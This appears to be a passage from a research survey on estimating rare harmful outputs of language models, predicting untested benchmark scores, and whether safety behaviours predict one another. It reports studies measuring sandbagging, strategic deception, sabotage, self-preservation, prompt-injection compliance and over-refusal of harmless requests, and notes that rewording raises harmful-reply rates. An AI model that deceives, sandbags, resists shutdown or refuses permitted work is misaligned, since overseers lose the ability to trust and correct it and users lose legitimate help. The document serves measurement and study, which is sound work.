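If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 probability of producing the misbehaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%, even though no prompt is especially dangerous. Forecasts of this overall risk from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

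Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, which is quick to compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in three-quarters of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

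They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under the operating instructions that made such answers most likely. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had raised the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

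In all these experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues forecast the effect of having more prompts, but didn't study what happens when the kind of prompt changes, as it would if attackers adapted to the model.

### Borrowing replies from a less safe model

Estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling, which earlier sections used to reweight inputs. Here the weights apply to replies. The researchers change the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the difference:

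estimate = average of [P_real(reply) / P_unsafe(reply)] × harmful

The last term is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful reply with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. Of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's probability. A sample of 500 replies from the real model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

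The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the real model. If the real model usually leaks dangerous information inside a fictional story, and the unsafe version nearly always states it openly, the sample may contain no stories and the estimate will be much too low. Making the model as unsafe as possible is a bad strategy for this reason. Angell and colleagues adjust how strongly they alter the activations, mix in the real model's word choices, and sometimes switch to the real model after the first few words. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose these settings.

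The researchers first sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them over 10,000 random attempts at each. The researchers' estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match those from direct sampling.

Direct sampling on this scale can't confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so the smallest estimates depend on the method's assumptions. When harm is this rare, the grader's false flags can also far outnumber its true ones. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but most outside testers don't.

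The estimates varied enormously with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the most dangerous of the 25 versions. A developer who tested only the original wording could badly underestimate the risk from ordinary users who ask the same thing differently.

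Testing many wordings helps. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one test prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will. Angell and colleagues measured F on 30% of their rephrased requests and accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so most of the requests in the 70% were rewordings of questions that also appeared in the 30%. Real users would also ask new questions.

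### Rare inputs to a predictable model

Even a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt can fail on very rare inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a particular token would be the top choice of one-, two- and four-layer transformers given random inputs. They ran over four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of the events.

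Importance sampling worked best. It searched for inputs that made the token more likely and then reweighted them. The main alternative didn't need to find any input that produced the token. It split the model's final activations for each input into two parts, assumed that the parts vary independently, and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into more than four billion artificial ones.

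Wu and Hilton remain interested in the alternative to searching because a search can fail completely. For example, a program might misbehave only when a scrambled version of its input equals a secret code. Finding such an input could be infeasible, even though the probability of misbehaviour is easy to estimate by treating the scrambled values as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that importance sampling searches often failed for the rarest tokens, giving an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had replaced these zeros using a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. The pairing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate rare events because its two parts aren't really independent.

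Parulekar and Liu instead approach the rare event in stages. Their method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates new ones near them, and repeats. Multiplying the share that passes each stage gives the final probability, so nine stages that each pass 10% give 1 in a billion. The method has its own bias, because it generates new activations from an approximation of the real distribution.

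The best method depended on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate by its ratio to the truth. With R as the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

R − ln R − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The pairing method tends to overestimate, so it could beat the staged method under penalties like this. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, the staged method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side.

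A very small probability is reassuring only for inputs like those in the test. If every possible input is at most k times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure is at most k times as likely too. A failure with a probability of 1 in a billion could reach 1 in 1,000 if its triggers became a million times more common. An attacker who found one trigger could easily cause this. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to include every input that might occur in deployment, even with a tiny probability. However, broadening the distribution makes the probabilities that a developer has to estimate smaller.

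## Predicting a model's untested benchmark scores

A developer may also want to know how a model would score on a benchmark that nobody has run on it. Running a full set of benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, and developers repeat many of them for each version of a model during training. To skip some of these tests, they can predict the missing scores from the scores the model already has, using other models' scores as reference data.

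The simplest predictor is a straight line relating two benchmarks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fitted one to 34 leading models, predicting their scores on the GPQA Diamond science questions from their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs:

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

A model that fixes 80% of the bugs should therefore answer 87.4% of the science questions correctly, with a 95% prediction interval of plus or minus 16.2 points. That interval runs from 71% to 104%, although no score can exceed 100%. Google's models scored about 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's about 6.9 points below it, so it would help to know whether a model leans towards science or coding.

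### A table with most of its cells empty

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes BenchPress, a predictor that uses many benchmarks at once. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores in a table of 84 models by 133 benchmarks, in which only 2,604 cells, or 23.3%, contain a score. BenchPress fills in the rest with a technique from recommender systems, which use other viewers' ratings to predict how a viewer would rate a film.

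Predicting untested scores only works if the scores follow a simple pattern. If every score depended on a single ability, one score would determine all of a model's others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that about two numbers per model, called factors, work best. They hid some scores and tried to recover them with different numbers of factors, and two gave the lowest error. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no missing scores, but this is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors would completely explain any table of that size once the benchmark averages were subtracted.

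The first factor is general capability, and models with a high value on it tend to do better on nearly every benchmark. The second factor mostly separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for web search and competition mathematics.

### From known scores to missing ones

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to a logit:

logit(s) = ln(s / (100 − s))

This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 95% to 96.6% counts as much as going from 50% to 60%. It also keeps predictions between 0 and 100 when BenchPress converts them back. BenchPress standardizes the stretched scores by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average for models tested on that benchmark.

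Write x_mb for the resulting value for model m on benchmark b. The prediction is

x̂_mb = x̄ + (x̄_m − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + u_m · v_b

Here x̄ is the average of all known values, x̄_m is the model's average and x̄_b is the benchmark's average. The bracketed terms are the model's offset, which reflects its overall strength, and the benchmark's offset, which reflects its difficulty. The last term multiplies each of two numbers describing the model by the matching number for the benchmark, then adds the two products. It can capture, for example, a model that is better at coding than its overall strength suggests.

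The earlier standardisation set every benchmark's average to zero, so x̄ and the benchmark offset are also zero. BenchPress restores each benchmark's difficulty when it converts the prediction to a percentage. The model offset is a rough measure of general capability, so it gives the completed table a third way to vary, in addition to the two factors.

BenchPress chooses u and v to minimise the squared errors on the known cells, plus a penalty of λ = 0.1 times the sum of their squares. Solving for both at once is hard, but if v is fixed, finding each model's u is an ordinary regression, and the reverse is also true. Alternating least squares therefore starts from random numbers, solves for every u, then for every v, and repeats. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts. With a single factor, the step for one model is

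u = Σ v_b r_b / (Σ v_b² + λ)

where r_b is the part of a known score that the offsets don't explain.

Suppose a developer has tested a new model on one coding benchmark and one mathematics benchmark, and wants to predict its score on a second coding benchmark. To keep the example short, we use one factor and take v as known from earlier steps.

| Benchmark | Average logit | Standard deviation | v | New model's score | Standardised |
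|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 1 | −1 | 77% | 0.2 |
| Coding B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | unknown | unknown |

The model scores higher on mathematics than on coding, but compared with other models it is stronger at coding. Its average standardised score is 0.6, with coding 0.4 above that average and mathematics 0.4 below. So u = (0.4 + 0.4) / 2.1 = 0.38, and the prediction for Coding B is 0.6 + 0.38 = 0.98. Converting back gives a logit of 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 1.18, or a score of 77%. The model's offset alone would have given 71%.

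### How accurate the completed table is

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when each benchmark's average was used as the prediction. Repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and different testing software can shift a score by more than 5. A typical BenchPress error is therefore about as large as the difference between two ways of running the test.

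A median error doesn't show how large the worst errors are. The intervals around the predictions had to be about 27 points wide to include the true score 90% of the time. BenchPress ranked two models correctly on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, or 92.1% when their true scores were at least five points apart.

The method also works on other tables. On an August 2026 version with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. On HELM, a public leaderboard, it was 2.9 points, but simply guessing each benchmark's median score already worked well there, with an error of 4.1 points.

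A language model can also make these predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 a model's known scores and the scores of the five most similar models, and asked it to predict a missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points, lower than BenchPress's. When they replaced the names of models and benchmarks with neutral labels, the error rose to 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's. The advantage therefore came from what GPT-5.5 had learned about the models and benchmarks, perhaps including memorised published scores. It would probably be smaller for an unreleased model with no published scores.

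### Which benchmarks to run

A developer who can afford to run only a few benchmarks should choose the ones that best predict scores on the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a set by repeatedly adding the benchmark that most reduced the prediction error over the whole table of scores. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Predictions from these five scores had a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set of five.

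Both figures understate the error to expect on a new model. The search chose the benchmarks and measured the error on the same table, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against reading the result as a test on new data. They also counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so up to 16% of the errors are zero for this reason. At 16%, the reported median would be the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

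Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compares selection methods on models that played no part in the selection. The recommended method, facility location, gives each benchmark credit for its correlation with the closest benchmark in the chosen set A:

F(A) = Σ_j max_{i in A} r_ij

Here r_ij is the correlation between benchmarks i and j across models, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a developer has already run a chemistry test. A second chemistry test has a correlation of 0.95 with the first, so running it would add only 0.05 to F. A mathematics test and a coding test each have a correlation of 0.3 with the chemistry tests and 0.8 with each other. Running the mathematics test would add 1.2, with 0.7 for itself and 0.5 for coding. A test unrelated to all the others would add 1.0, all of it for itself.

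Choosing the best addition at each step always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible F. This guarantee applies to the estimated correlations and does not cover how accurate the predictions will be.

Two older methods instead choose benchmarks for the information in their scores. Entropy would pick the unrelated test in this example because the chemistry score is least useful for predicting it. Mutual information favours benchmarks whose scores can be predicted well from the others, even if they don't help predict those others. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information, but that result depended on how rounding errors had broken an exact tie. In the new comparison on 11 tables, facility location was never significantly worse than either method and was significantly better in about half of the settings.

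Careful selection often improves predictions only slightly over random choice. On MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects and scores for 5,452 models, the five subjects that facility location chose explained 91.9% of the variation in the others, compared with 89.0% for five random subjects. Selection helped more on a very small budget, but only when it took costs into account. With 1% of MMLU's questions, the version of the method that does so explained 83.6% of the variation, compared with 70.7% for random choice and 37.3% for the version that ignores costs.

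On an older BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no method of choosing benchmarks was significantly better than choosing at random. The five benchmarks chosen by one method, which uses combinations of benchmarks, should have explained 75.6% of the variation by the method's own estimate. On held-out models the figure was −8.5%, slightly worse than predicting the average for every benchmark. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. This result is compatible with BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points, because Smola used a simpler predictor and squared errors, which give a few large misses a lot of weight. However, the result is a good reason not to expect an error of 3.93 points on the next model.

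### Predicting models that are new to the table

When a company releases a model, the existing table of scores covers only older models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this for 27 models from 2025. For each, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, then used a few of the new model's scores to predict the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

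The improvement from five known scores to ten comes mostly from counting known scores as zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the table. When ten of them are known, their errors are zero, so the median error is the smallest of the errors on the eleven predicted scores. The table shows this model and another with few scores, followed by the three models with the most.

| Model | Scores in the table | Error with 1 known | With 5 known | With 10 known |
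|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

For the last three models, where known scores have less effect on the median, five more scores reduced the error by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. The prediction error for a new model is therefore likely to be about 4 to 6 points after ten tests. The first few scores help much more, because a single score gives little information about where a model's strengths lie.

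The simulation also left out scores for which BenchPress could not make a prediction. These presumably include scores on benchmarks so new that no earlier model had been tested on them, and companies often introduce such benchmarks along with their latest models.

### When to distrust a prediction

The age of the reference models affects prediction accuracy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted benchmark scores for the newest third of their models from three known scores per model, using either the oldest third or the middle third as reference data. The predictions were significantly better with the middle third. One likely reason is that nearly all the older models fail the hardest tests, so their scores provide little information about which abilities those tests require.

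A model is also harder to predict if no other model resembles it. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target's, the prediction errors grew. They advise against relying on BenchPress for a model with an unusual mix of strengths. They suggest fitting trends in a few general abilities instead when predicting a much stronger model from weaker ones alone.

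Some benchmarks are harder to predict because models' scores on them vary widely. If every model scores between 85% and 90%, guessing the average will be close, but if scores run from 10% to 90%, the same approach can be far off. Predictions are better for benchmarks that many models have been tested on and that are closely related to another benchmark in the table. The related benchmark needn't be on the same topic, since removing every benchmark in the same category made no detectable difference.

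Disagreement between predictors is another warning sign that a prediction may be wrong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted each missing score with a dozen other completion methods and with stronger and weaker penalties in BenchPress. They then trained a small network to estimate BenchPress's error from the spread of these predictions and from facts about the table, such as how many scores the model had. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the smallest estimated errors, and 3.1 points for the 60% with the smallest.

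A developer could use these ratings to decide which tests to skip. But all the methods use the same table, so they can all give the same wrong answer if a new model doesn't fit the old pattern. The network also learned from cells hidden at random in that table, and nobody has shown that its ratings work as well for models released later.

### Running part of a benchmark

BenchPress uses only overall scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) points out that such methods discard information about which questions each model got right. A developer who has this information can run a new model on some of a benchmark's questions and predict its results on the rest.

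Predictions of untested benchmark scores can fail badly when the new model is stronger than those used to fit the prediction method. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fitted several methods to weaker models, then used them to predict the scores of the strongest 30% from a tenth of the questions. Nearly all did worse than averaging the new model's results on a random tenth. The exception was a method that corrects its predictions for bias.

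*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) combines such a correction with a method that fills in a table of results. Each row is a model and each column is a question or other prompt. Earlier models have results on many or all of the prompts, while the new model has results only on a random sample. The method fills in the table, then applies prediction-powered inference, using the filled-in values in place of a grader's verdicts.

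Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts and the developer runs the new model on 200. The predictions average 70% over all 1,000 prompts. On the 200 tested prompts, the predictions average 69% but the model gets 64% right, so the predictions are 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 65%. Combining the 200 measured results with uncorrected predictions for the other 800 would give 69%.

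Fisch and colleagues divide the tested prompts into ten groups and predict each group's results from a table with those results hidden, so that no result is used to predict itself. They also weight the predictions as *PPI++* does.

CollabEval was tested on five benchmarks, covering instructions, general knowledge, sourced answers, translation and software repair. When the new model had run only a small share of the prompts, CollabEval's confidence intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those from the tested prompts alone, and 30% narrower on some benchmarks. It needed about 45% of the prompts to match the precision that a plain average reached with 60%. Filling in the missing results without a correction produced intervals that missed the true score too often.

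The choice of earlier models affected only the width of the intervals. They were widest when all the earlier models were weak, but they still contained the true score about as often as they should. A developer comparing two new models should run both on the same prompts, because some of the random error from the choice of prompts then cancels out.

These savings are smaller than those BenchPress claims, and CollabEval can't predict a new model's score on a benchmark the model hasn't started. But CollabEval's estimates are right on average even if the new model doesn't resemble the old ones.

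### One ability or several

If two factors predict most scores, a new benchmark may not measure anything new. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested this possibility on four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks with many steps. The data came from a leaderboard with 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting). The main tests used the 96 configurations with a score on every benchmark.

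The first test, a structural one, counted a factor as real only if it explained more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The first factor explained as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The second explained only as much as 0.9 of a benchmark, which random data would often exceed. Only one factor passed, even after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, so there was no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

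In the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the factors, though these methods were less accurate overall.

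The tests give different results because they have different standards. A weak second factor can improve predictions slightly and still be too weak to distinguish from chance among 96 configurations. The predictive test is the relevant one for filling in missing scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors in much the same way.

Neither result shows that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. The extra factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks about as much as they improved predictions of the economic ones, and Zhu predicted each economic benchmark partly from the other three. Zhu didn't run the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

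Zhu also found that release date explains about half of the variation in the first factor. Benchmarks therefore correlate partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true change could be zero. If the drop is real, score prediction will work less well for comparing models from the same month than for comparing models from different years.

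Adding more factors won't help predict scores on a benchmark that has little in common with the rest. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the typical benchmark's highest correlation with another benchmark is 0.97, though some of these correlations are based on only five models. A suite of safety tests has the lowest such correlation, 0.62.

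## Whether one safety behaviour predicts another

A developer who has tested a model for honesty might hope the score also helps predict untested behaviours, such as sandbagging. This kind of inference works fairly well for capabilities, where about two factors predict most benchmark scores. In 2026 three research teams looked for a similar pattern in safety scores and reached different conclusions.

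The value of a known score depends on its correlation r with the unknown one across models. If the relationship is linear, predicting the unknown score from the known one leaves

remaining spread = √(1 − r²) × original spread

Suppose scores on a sandbagging test have a standard deviation of 10 points, so guessing the average is typically off by about 10. Predicting from a score on another test reduces the typical error to 6 points if the correlation between the tests is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.22, the error is still 9.8 points, so the other score is almost useless. The last column of the table shows how often two models rank in the same order on both tests, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

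| Correlation | Remaining spread | Pairs of models in the same order on both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 67% |
| 0.22 | 98% | 57% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

### One factor, three factors or none

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the finances of a business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user cites experience at a famous start-up programme. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations from 1 to 5.

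Across models, the average correlation between two of the 37 behaviour scores was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variation between models, and no other component explained more than it would in random data. Petrova and Burden interpret the first component as a general alignment factor and suggest that developers could test a few well-chosen behaviours as proxies for the rest.

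This would work much better for some behaviours than for others. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the factor. Strategic deception has a loading of 0.96, so the factor explains 93% of its variation, and long-term sabotage has a loading of 0.93. Sandbagging has a loading of only 0.23, so the factor explains just 5% of its variation. Behaving well when aware of a test (0.37) and accepting correction (0.47) are also weakly related to the factor. One reason is that nearly every model scored close to the maximum on these behaviours, which leaves little variation to predict. Harder scenarios might show a stronger relationship or no relationship at all.

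Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.11, but with 24 models a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero. Petrova and Burden take the negative loading to mean that models with better overall scores are less inclined to preserve themselves. However, they give a model the top mark for supporting a switch that could shut it down, so a negative loading would mean that models with better overall scores did slightly worse on self-preservation.

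Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used eight existing benchmarks and found more than one factor. They collected answers from 192 models, 134 of which had complete results. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, estimates an ability θ for each model from the questions it passes. The chance that a model gives the safe answer to a question is

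P(safe answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is the same function that turned a probe's score into a probability. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of passing.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and analysed the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical criteria favour two factors over three, but all reject a single factor.

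A single safety score can be misleading. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. But these models tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous (−0.67 to −0.77). A model could improve its scores on the first two benchmarks by refusing almost everything. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a correlation of −0.56 with scores on a benchmark of harmful requests in unusual literary styles.

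Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found even less agreement among benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user. Wang and colleagues had scores on all three for 18 models. The table shows four of these models, and higher scores are safer. The R-Judge score is the share of harmless records that the model called harmless.

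| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge. Wang and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks, a figure that apparently includes two knowledge tests. Across all models with both scores, the correlations between the safety benchmarks were 0.30 for R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 for R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A developer who chose a model by one of these scores would have little idea how it ranked on the others.

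### Shared graders and formats

Petrova and Burden used one grader, one scoring scale and one style of test for all 37 behaviours. A model's cautious tone could have led the grader to give it higher marks for honesty, privacy and everything else, making the scores correlate even if the behaviours didn't. There is some reason to suspect this, because the grader and the human raters rarely agreed on which specific faults a reply contained, even though their scores correlated at 0.84.

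Petrova and Burden checked for one such bias, the Claude grader favouring Claude models. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro regrade about 450 conversations, and both scored Claude models higher by about as much as the Claude grader did. Their scores correlated with the original ones at 0.77 and 0.72. Favouritism towards Claude is therefore an unlikely explanation, but all three graders could still be biased towards the same style.

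*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* scores each of its eight benchmarks with that benchmark's own method, which should make a spurious general factor less likely. However, the contextual-harm factor is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks scored by matching fixed strings of text, so it may partly reflect how models phrase their refusals.

The format of a question also affects measured safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice questions with versions of the same questions that had no answer options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them. Gringras scored the two formats differently, which may explain some of the gap. In another check, replacing a language-model grader with a search for refusal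 keywords would have changed four of five findings, reversing some of them.

Even tests of the same skill can rank models differently if they extract and score answers in different ways. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks in which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. The benchmarks had incompatible extraction and scoring rules, and their rankings of 10 models had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.29, which means that only about 65% of pairs came in the same order. Yet a single component explained 95.25% of the variation across the paper's full set of tasks, so a dominant factor does not guarantee that two tests will rank models the same way.

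Researchers could separate the effects of behaviour and method on scores by measuring each of several behaviours with several methods. If honesty scores from one grader correlate more with the same grader's privacy scores than with honesty scores from a different test, the scores reflect the method more than the behaviour. Psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed this design in 1959. None of the three teams applied it in full.

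### Too few models, and too many relatives

Early in their project, Wang and colleagues had seven models with both R-Judge and AgentHarm scores. The correlation between the scores was −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising danger were more likely to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is roughly what chance would produce for unrelated scores.

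The sample of eighteen models is also small. If the models were independent, a 95% interval around 0.02 would run from about −0.45 to 0.48, so a moderately useful correlation remains possible. Other studies that report disagreement also use few models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10. This measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found 0.07 for eight bias tests on nine models, and acknowledges that a sample this small can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

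Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have a much larger sample, with 134 models, but many of them are closely related. The full list of 192 includes 36 of Alibaba's Qwen models and 19 from Mistral, and two entries appear to be the same model under different names. Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated their correlation of 0.02 with one developer left out at a time, and the results ranged from −0.22 to 0.39.

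Relatedness between models also affects what a correlation can predict. Suppose one company invests heavily in safety and its models score about 4.6 on both honesty and privacy, while another's score about 3.0 on both. The correlation across all the models will be high. But among the first company's models, small differences in honesty may be unrelated to small differences in privacy. The correlation would help a customer choose between the two companies, but it wouldn't help the first company predict whether its next model will be worse at privacy. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their general factor may simply reflect developers training for many kinds of good behaviour at once.

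The strength of a correlation also depends on how widely the models vary. Overall scores in Petrova and Burden's test ran from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their sample included both very weak and very strong models. A correlation of 0.8 in a varied group falls to about 0.55 in a group with half the spread on the known score. A developer choosing between three leading models should therefore expect a weaker correlation than the published one.

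### Similar behaviours predict each other best

These problems make it hard to say how many factors there are, but the correlations follow a sensible pattern. The strongest are between tests of nearly the same thing, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. R-Judge and AgentHarm are unrelated, which is not surprising because R-Judge tests whether a model recognises danger in someone else's actions, while AgentHarm tests whether it declines to do harm itself.

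A benchmark's scoring rule can also make its name misleading. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent tried to do it and failed, which may have helped Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, reach the top of the list. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

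It may be easier to shorten the tests than to infer one behaviour from another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 questions for each of their three factors, which together make up less than 2% of the full set. On models not used to select the questions, the short tests gave almost the same rankings as the full ones for refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.94), and fairly similar rankings for contextual harm (0.89) and truthfulness (0.83). Sets of 25 random questions did nearly as well for the first two factors, but their correlation for truthfulness was only 0.67.

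### Separating safety from capability

Two safety scores may also correlate because both depend on general capability. A more capable model knows more facts, which raises its score on a truthfulness test, and understands instructions better, which may help it notice a manipulative request. *Safetywashing* (2024), a large meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, found that scores on many of them correlate strongly with capability, so a company could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. It recommends benchmarks designed to exclude capability, such as measures of calibration, on which a model can do well without knowing more.

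For existing scores, analysts can adjust with a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two scores x and y after removing what a capability measure c predicts about each:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xc · r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

If honesty and privacy scores correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability, the partial correlation between honesty and privacy, controlling for capability, is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.22. Capability then accounts for most of the apparent link between the two.

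Petrova and Burden had scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for 19 of their models. These scores had a correlation of 0.72 with their general alignment factor, so capability accounts for about half of the factor's variation. They didn't repeat the analysis controlling for capability. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, a rough calculation suggests that the average correlation between two behaviours would fall from 0.54 to about 0.33. The behaviours would still be related, but too weakly to predict individual ones.

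Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not adjust for capability. This matters most for their truthfulness factor, because TruthfulQA scores are known to correlate strongly with capability.

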